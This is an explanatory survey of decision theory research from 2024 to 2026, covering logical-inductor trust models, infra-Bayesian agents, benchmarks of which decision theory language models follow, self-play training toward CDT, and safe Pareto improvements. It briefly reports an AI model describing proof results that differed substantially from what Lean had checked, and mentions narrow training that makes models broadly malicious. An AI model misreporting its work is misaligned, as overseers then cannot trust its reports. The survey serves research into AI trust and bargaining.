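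An unsigned paper, *Tiling Without Omniscience*, addresses the demanding assumption in step 3. If the agent undervalues its future choice by some amount, its preference for rewiring itself can be no larger than that amount, because the other steps do not magnify the error. An agent that faces the same decisions repeatedly and tries every combination of actions infinitely often can make its average error over time approach zero. This does not rule out permanent self-modification, which could happen on a single occasion, because the average would still approach zero if the agent strongly preferred to rewire itself on the 10th, 100th and 1,000th occasions and so on.

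### When one inductor should trust another

Demski has since "de-prioritized these questions of perfecting decision theory", according to *Abram Demski*, MATS's description of the research on which he mentors newcomers. He now wants to model something a little closer to what happens in the leading AI companies. Another version of the page, probably older, begins with the problem of an agent trusting itself and puts more weight on applicants knowing UDT than logical induction. The version quoted here does not ask for knowledge of UDT and calls familiarity with logical induction a big plus.

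Demski still thinks theory matters because a safety technique is only as good as the argument that it is safe. The best existing arguments for and against the danger of AI are informal, and he wants to make them precise enough to show their assumptions. UDT was a way to study trust under the widest possible range of decision problems. Updateful agents cover a narrower range, but the mathematics they need already exists.

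The new model has two logical inductors. One represents humanity's scientific and philosophical progress, and its prices show what people believe at each stage of their thinking. The other represents an AI system that improves over time. The question is when the first has good reason to adopt the second's judgements. The model also covers moral questions, where people have to give an AI system feedback while still unsure of the answers. It might also help show when a series of self-improving AI systems would go well or badly.

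Demski described his progress in *What comes with cheap math?*, a post from mid-2026. He had started from *Deference Done Better*, a philosophy paper that defines deferring to an expert as preferring to make any decision with the expert's opinions instead of one's own. He restated its results in terms of logical induction, which gave him a general test of whether an AI system deserves trust. He and a collaborator, Anson Berns, then applied the test to particular designs. Demski looked mainly for designs that pass, and Berns for reasons designs fail.

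They did most of this in two months with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, which they asked to verify everything in the proof checker Lean. Demski had not read the Lean proofs, or even the formal statements of the theorems. Instead, he questioned the model about them and studied the arguments in ordinary mathematical language. Several times he found large gaps between the result the model had described and the one Lean had checked, and he expected to find more. He was not confident that he was working faster than before. Lean can check that a theorem follows from its assumptions, but not whether those assumptions describe people and AI systems well, and he thought human judgement on this was now the bottleneck. He published the raw conversations so that others could join in, and planned to rewrite the results himself.

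The agents in this model take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, and the model leaves out updatelessness and self-fulfilling predictions. It covers only whether a system is learning from the right feedback, not whether training gives it the goals that the feedback describes. Demski listed these gaps as work for anyone who wanted to help. He has not disowned the older research, and in May 2026 he was still editing LessWrong's *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, a short page that defines the subject. But the page lists only three main posts, the latest of which is *Geometric UDT*.

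## Who else continued the decision theory and the bargaining work, 2024 to 2026

Like Demski, Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel were looking for an agent that keeps to its earlier plans and still learns. They took a different approach, infra-Bayesianism, which MIRI promoted in 2020 and which newcomers to the field had begun turning into working software by 2026. People outside MIRI did most of the other work. Several groups tested which decision theory language models follow, and the Center on Long-Term Risk and the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld studied how agents can bargain without disaster.

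### Planning for the worst case

An infra-Bayesian agent uses ordinary probabilities for things like coin tosses. Where it has no basis for a probability, it keeps a set of hypotheses and judges each policy by its result under the hypothesis where that policy does worst. Economists call this second kind of uncertainty Knightian, after Frank Knight.

The agent behaves much like one following UDT because of how it handles evidence. An ordinary agent that sees a coin land heads forgets about tails and gives heads a probability of one. An infra-Bayesian agent leaves heads at its original weight and adds a fixed sum for what its policy would have earned on tails. In counterfactual mugging, with $10 to pay and $100 to win, it reasons as follows after seeing heads:

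1. Heads keeps its weight of one half, so paying costs 0.5 × $10 = $5.
2. If the policy is to pay, tails contributes a fixed 0.5 × $100 = $50. If the policy is to refuse, it contributes nothing.
3. Paying is therefore worth $45 and refusing is worth $0, just as before the flip.

The agent then rescales its results, which doesn't change their order as long as it treats both policies alike. So it pays Omega.

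Carrying old branches along in this way raises Demski's problem of Lizard World, where imaginary lizards reward agents for being updateful. Suppose the agent has no probability for Lizard World and considers only the worst case. If it pays Omega with probability *x*, it expects $4,950 × *x* on Earth and *R* × (1 − *x*) in Lizard World, where *R* is the lizards' full reward for never paying. The agent maximizes the smaller of these amounts by making them equal, at *x* = *R* / (4,950 + *R*). A reward of $5 billion, which would make an agent following UDT refuse Omega, makes this agent pay almost every time. But if the lizards offer only $50, it pays 1% of the time. Worst-case reasoning therefore keeps huge imaginary rewards from making the agent refuse, but it lets small ones do so, which they didn't before.

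In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built what they call the first working agent of this kind. Fourteen of the fifteen authors share first authorship. The other, Paul Rapoport, mentored them through SPAR, a research programme, and also worked with Demski on *Understanding Trust*.

They wanted an agent that can handle being predicted. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it, usually assumes that the world responds to the system's actions and not to its policy, the rule it uses to choose them. A common kind of learner, which estimates the value of each action, can go wrong in Newcomb's problem because taking both boxes always pays a little more, whatever the predictor expects. James Bell and colleagues had shown in 2021 that such learners may never reach the best policy.

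In Aryal and colleagues' version, the transparent box holds $1 and the opaque box holds $10 or nothing. The agent takes one box with probability *p*, and the predictor, who reads this policy, has accuracy *a*. She predicts one box with probability *p*(2*a* − 1) + (1 − *a*), so the policy is worth

11 − 10*a* + *p*(20*a* − 11) dollars.

When the predictor is 90% accurate, always taking one box earns an average of $9, compared with $2 for always taking both. Taking one box is better whenever accuracy is above 55%, and the agent chose the best policy at every accuracy tested.

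This result is weaker than it may seem, because they gave the agent all the payoffs and the predictor's exact accuracy. With only one hypothesis, the agent had nothing to learn and no worst case to guard against, so any agent that compares whole policies would have done the same. The infra-Bayesian part matters only if the agent doesn't know the accuracy. If it knows only that the accuracy is between 50% and 90%, always taking one box is worth at least $5 on average, while choosing by a fair coin is worth $5.50 at any accuracy, so an infra-Bayesian agent would toss the coin.

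Another experiment tested the effect of starting with a bad prior. An agent repeatedly chooses between two slot machines, one of which pays out more often. In a risky world, that machine also has a small chance of costing the agent 1,000. Unlike the infra-Bayesian agent, the ordinary Bayesian agents start with a probability that the world is risky. Regret is how much less an agent earned than it could have with full knowledge.

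| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent avoids the disaster that a bad prior causes, but in a mostly safe world its median regret is about a hundred times that of a Bayesian agent with a good prior. Soto had worried about this kind of bad prior in updateless agents. The experiment involves no predictors or other agents, so it provides little evidence about bargaining.

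Aryal and colleagues' software handles only small problems in which the situation doesn't change from one step to the next, but they were already working on extending it. Kosoy's own programme was also still recruiting in January 2026, when a post on *Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform*, her page of short notes on LessWrong, invited applications to work with her through PIBBSS.

### Functional decision theory among philosophers

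FDT has had less success in academic philosophy. A web search for journal articles about it published since 2024 found none, though it may have missed papers that discuss the theory under another name. Philosophical work on Newcomb's problem continues, and the preprint *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) cites Yudkowsky and Soares's paper alongside the standard works on CDT.

Benjamin Levinstein, who defended FDT with Soares in 2020, still publishes on related questions. *Tickles, iteration, and habits* (Easwaran, Levinstein and Shear, 2026) returns to the old "tickle defence" of EDT, which holds that a person with the smoking lesion would notice a craving. Once they know about the craving, smoking gives them no further evidence about the lesion, so EDT permits smoking. If that defence works, FDT loses one of its main advantages over EDT.

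Most of the open argument about FDT has taken place on blogs and forums. According to a critical essay subtitled *Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, at most a handful of academic decision theorists accept FDT. Its author is sympathetic to the LessWrong community but thinks it often makes philosophical mistakes, especially about decision theory.

In a discussion of the essay, a defender of FDT imagined hiring someone who would then have a chance to steal from the employer's house. A follower of CDT would steal once inside, so nobody who could predict this would hire him. A critic asked why, in this story, the applicant can bind himself not to steal by deciding to follow FDT but can't bind himself in any other way. This objection resembles the defence of standard decision theory that Meacham argued against in 2009.

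Supporters have also become more careful about what they claim. One commenter, discussing the statement that *Functional decision theory has open problems within it, but it is correct*, understood MIRI to be confident only about logical decision theories, a wider family in which FDT is one version with known faults. The commenter therefore thought it would probably be dangerous to tell Anthropic's model Claude to follow FDT exactly, and better to explain what a good decision theory should achieve.

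*Contaminated Worlds Theory*, an essay on a personal website, suggests that FDT may need so little logic that someone could still develop the theory of logical counterfactuals it lacks, despite the limits Gödel and Turing proved. The essay calls this speculative.

### Which theory language models follow

In December 2024 Oesterheld and colleagues published a set of questions for language models about Newcomb-like problems. The current version, DTBench, has 537 multiple-choice questions. Of these, 407 have correct answers and test whether a model can work out what follows in a given situation. The other 130 ask what the model itself favours.

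*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) uses such questions to measure how alike two models are. One asks whether waking up late causes heart attacks if a gene causes both. Another asks whether Alice, who is about to play Newcomb's problem with both boxes transparent, should buy and wear a sleep mask. Buying the mask makes sense if she follows EDT. If she can see the million, she will take both boxes, and the predictor knows this, so the million won't be there. If she can't see, she will take one box, so the million will be there.

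Scores on the questions that have correct answers have risen almost to the maximum. Guessing at random gets 40%, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) reported in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 answered 98% correctly. So the best models now understand these problems well, at least as multiple-choice questions.

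More capable models also tend to reject CDT. The 2024 paper found that they were more likely to take one box in Newcomb's problem. In later results from the benchmark's creators, the correlation between understanding decision theory and rejecting CDT's answers was about 0.8 across all the models tested and 0.97 among Anthropic's models. Nobody knows why. Better reasoning may lead models away from CDT, but developers may also be training newer models on more text from LessWrong, where most people favour one box. DTBench mostly cannot distinguish EDT from FDT or UDT, because the three theories give the same answers to nearly all its questions.

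*Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder* (the last word refers to a puzzle about probability) describes an informal test from early 2026 meant to separate them. Seven models, including Claude Opus 4.5, ChatGPT 5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2, were given Newcomb's problem, and all seven took one box. In a 2020 survey, by contrast, about 39% of professional philosophers took both boxes, the most common answer. Six of the models also said they would smoke in the lesion case, and the seventh, Qwen3-Max, declined to answer. FDT recommends both taking one box and smoking.

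The test then replaced the million dollars with $1,001. DeepSeek assumed a predictor who is right 99% of the time and calculated:

- one box: 0.99 × $1,001 = $990.99
- both boxes: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $2,001 = $1,010.01

It switched to taking both, as did Kimi K2.5. Grok 4 arrived at about the same figures but still took one box. EDT and FDT both recommend taking both boxes here, since one box is better only if the predictor is right more than 99.95% of the time. Grok seems to have kept the well-known answer even though the reason for it no longer applied, though the post's author considered Grok more principled. The author asked each model only a few times and used the word "personal" in the question, so these results are only suggestive.

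Newer models say they prefer FDT when asked directly. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each did so in 100 out of 100 trials. But in another informal test, Fable took both boxes until the question included an instruction to ignore what most philosophers think. Its answer therefore depends partly on whose opinion it draws on, and a stated preference may not predict what a model would do with real money at stake.

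### Training a model towards causal decision theory

Oesterheld, Emery Cooper and Chi Nguyen feared that developers would unknowingly train AI systems to follow CDT. They set out their plans in a funding proposal on Manifund. Their main interest is acausal interaction, in which agents that may never communicate affect each other's choices because they reason alike or can predict each other. They think AI systems following CDT would cooperate less and be easier to exploit.

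They also think such a system might never correct itself. *Understanding Trust* explains that an agent following CDT wants to change its decision theory, but only so that it does well against predictors who examine it after the change. It has no causal reason to care about predictions already made. Theorists call the resulting decision theory "son of CDT", and an agent that has adopted it has no reason to change again.

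One experiment they proposed was to train a model on games against itself and see whether its opinions changed. Researchers have since run a similar experiment with Kimi K2.6, using a prisoner's dilemma against an identical copy. Each player gets 1 point if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 2 points and the other loses 1. The researchers generated 16 answers at a time and scored each by its average payoff against the other 15.

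If eight of the sixteen cooperate, each cooperator meets seven cooperators and eight defectors, and averages (7 − 8)/15, or about −0.07. Each defector meets eight cooperators and seven defectors, and averages 16/15, or about 1.07. Training therefore reinforces defection at every step, until all sixteen defect and score 0 instead of the 1 they would have scored if they had all cooperated.

After 70 steps of this training, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to say that CDT is the correct theory. On DTBench's questions about attitudes, 24 answers changed from EDT's to CDT's and only two changed the other way. The researchers had designed the training to make the effect easy to see. Commercial training is less direct, so its effect may be much weaker, but there is far more of it.

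*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* found that signals of similarity can lead models to cooperate, so training does not have to push models toward only one kind of behavior.

Decision theory is now a small part of what this group does. Oesterheld moved from Carnegie Mellon University to Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, where he works on "conceptual reasoning", meaning reasoning about questions that experiment or proof can't settle (MATS's *Caspar Oesterheld*). According to another MATS page, *Caspar Oesterheld (Redwood, conceptual reasoning capabilities)*, only a small minority of applicants are likely to suit projects on how AI systems reason about decision theory. The Manifund proposal had raised about $80,000 of its $800,000 goal by early 2026.

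These tests measure how existing models handle problems that MIRI's theorists studied. They don't address what an ideal agent should do, so none of them directly continues MIRI's research.

### Making the worst outcome less bad

The bargaining research that has advanced most since 2024 is on safe Pareto improvements, which Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced in 2022. Two parties agree to change a conflict so that, however it ends, neither is worse off than it would have been without the change. They don't need to agree on what is fair or on how the conflict would end. For example, two countries heading for war over a territory might instead hold a lottery that gives each the same chance of getting the territory as it would have had of winning the war.

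In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) give an example based on Chicken. Player B can also concede, but this is so bad for B that B would never choose it. Each cell lists A's payoff first.

| | B dares | B swerves | B concedes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A dares** | −9, −9 | 5, 1 | 8, 0 |
| **A swerves** | 1, 5 | 3, 3 | 8, 0 |

Before playing, A and B sign a binding agreement. Each will write "dare" or "swerve" on a piece of paper, and they will reveal the papers together. What they then do depends on what they wrote:

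- *A wrote "dare" and B wrote "swerve":* B concedes, which gives A 8, and A pays B 3. They end with 5 and 3.
- *A wrote "swerve" and B wrote "dare":* B concedes and A pays 5, so they end with 3 and 5.
- *Both wrote "swerve":* B concedes and A pays 4, so each gets 4.
- *Both wrote "dare":* they crash with probability 5/12 and otherwise both swerve, for an average of −2 each.

Every payoff is now half the old one plus 2.5, which is at least as much as before. This only rescales each player's payoffs, so the strategic position is the same. For instance, in the equilibrium where both players choose at random, each dares one time in six in both games. A player who expected to win the original game by daring should therefore expect to win the new one too, and both can sign without agreeing on who would have won.

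This relies on players treating two games with the same structure in the same way. It also requires some gain to share. Without B's option to concede, every outcome except a crash gives the players a total of 6, so they have nothing extra to divide. Sauerberg and Oesterheld create a gain by adding an outsider. If both players write "dare", they swerve instead of crashing but pay the outsider a total of 24. This leaves each with −9, as if they had crashed, so daring is as risky for them as before. The players sell this promise in advance. An outsider who expects each of them to dare one time in six will pay up to 24/36, or two-thirds of a unit, which the players split.

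They also generated 50,000 random two-player games of each size from three to nine actions per player. Letting players pay each other made safe improvements much more common and larger than earlier methods did. It also tended to make agreeing on an improvement harder, since payments can favour either side. The players therefore still face a milder form of the original bargaining problem, in which they lose only the extra gain if they fail to agree.

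### Programs that renegotiate

DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé partly solved the problem of choosing an improvement in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024). In the games they study, players submit programs that can read each other's code, the same setting in which FairBot cooperates with its copies.

In their example, two AI assistants choose a time for two people to meet. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first person and 1 to the second, slot 2 is worth 1 to the first and 3 to the second, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the assistants pick different slots, the meeting doesn't happen and both people get 0. Each person may think the other will probably give way, and so submit a program that always insists on their favourite slot. If both do this, they never meet, although each acted sensibly given what they believed.

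DiGiovanni and colleagues add a second stage. If the programs are about to fail, each announces a set of outcomes it would accept instead, and this set can depend on the other program's code. If the sets overlap, the programs choose an outcome from the overlap. If not, they fail.

Their main theorem gives the amount each player should be willing to accept, which is the worst payoff that player gets in any efficient outcome. An outcome is efficient if nobody could gain without someone else losing. In the meeting example, the efficient outcomes are slots 1 and 2, and the worst payoff for each person is 1. Under the theorem's assumptions, no player expects to lose by being willing to renegotiate up to that point. If players take such chances to cooperate whenever they expect to lose nothing by it, both get at least 1 and the meeting takes place, perhaps in slot 3, even if they disagree about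 what is fair. DiGiovanni and colleagues also proved that no higher payoff is guaranteed in this way.

The most important assumption is that other programs won't punish a player for being willing to renegotiate. The argument for this is that nobody would have a reason to, since the added outcomes don't benefit the other player at the first player's expense.

A further difficulty appears in the earlier game of Chicken, where a crash pays 0, swerving alone pays 2, and each driver is guaranteed 2. Suppose both drivers know that a crash will be turned into 2 each. If the other driver swerves, holding firm pays 8 and swerving pays 5. If the other holds firm, either choice pays 2. Neither driver has any reason to swerve, so both may hold firm and get 2, less than the 3.2 they average in the original game when each holds firm at random. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it guarantees only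 a minimum and takes the players' beliefs about each other as given. Sauerberg and Oesterheld's method avoids the difficulty by keeping a crash as bad, relative to the other outcomes, as it was in the original game.

### The Center on Long-Term Risk

DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé all worked at the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) in London when they wrote that paper. CLR tries to prevent s-risks, outcomes with suffering on an enormous scale, and sees conflict between powerful AI systems as one possible cause. It has closer ties to MIRI's theorists than any other group working on bargaining. Clifton and Macé also co-wrote *Open-minded updatelessness*, the starting point for Demski's later work, and Soto had discussed his ideas with CLR's staff.

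CLR lost several people in 2024 and 2025. Clifton stepped down as executive director in January 2025. Tristan Cook became managing director and Mia Taylor research director, but Taylor left in August. CLR also cut back its efforts to build a community of researchers, and in late 2025 it was trying to raise $400,000 for 2026.

In 2025 it narrowed its research to two main subjects. One was safe Pareto improvements, where it moved from theorems towards drafting policies that AI companies could adopt. It also studied when AI systems would fail to use such improvements on their own, and when promoting them might backfire. For 2026 it planned to turn the drafts into specific requests, and possibly to include ways to get AI systems to think about open-minded decision theory.

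CLR's other subject was the personas of language models, the characters they take on. Its researchers helped discover that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it malicious in general, and they worked on a simple way to prevent this. This research has little to do with decision theory, but one unpublished part bears on bargaining. CLR was testing whether training a model on games where one side's gain is always the other's loss makes it spiteful. Two purely spiteful agents would have no safe improvements to agree on, since anything that helped one would hurt the other.

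### How early to commit

It is unclear whether anyone still studies logical time as a separate subject. Demski's Eventual Learning rule, from August 2024, comes closest to addressing the practical question of how early in its reasoning an agent should commit, but it does not specify how old the agent's beliefs should be when it acts on them. Oesterheld's group hoped to extend DTBench to measure how updateless a model is, which would at least show how firmly existing models keep to a plan after learning more.

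The papers on safe improvements mostly assume that players have not yet begun to race to commit first. DiGiovanni and colleagues have their players submit programs at the same time, so neither can gain by thinking less and committing first. Sauerberg and Oesterheld require that players make no other commitments before they sell their promise to an outsider. They explain that a player could otherwise raise the price by committing to something dangerous.

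A safe improvement can still help agents that have already committed, if their commitments leave room for it. Two drivers who have each resolved to dare could keep that resolve in Sauerberg and Oesterheld's first game by writing "dare", and would then get −2 each instead of −9. But an agent that has committed to driving straight ahead whatever anyone proposes cannot accept this improvement. In a commitment race, the agents that commit earliest are the least likely to have thought of adding an exception.
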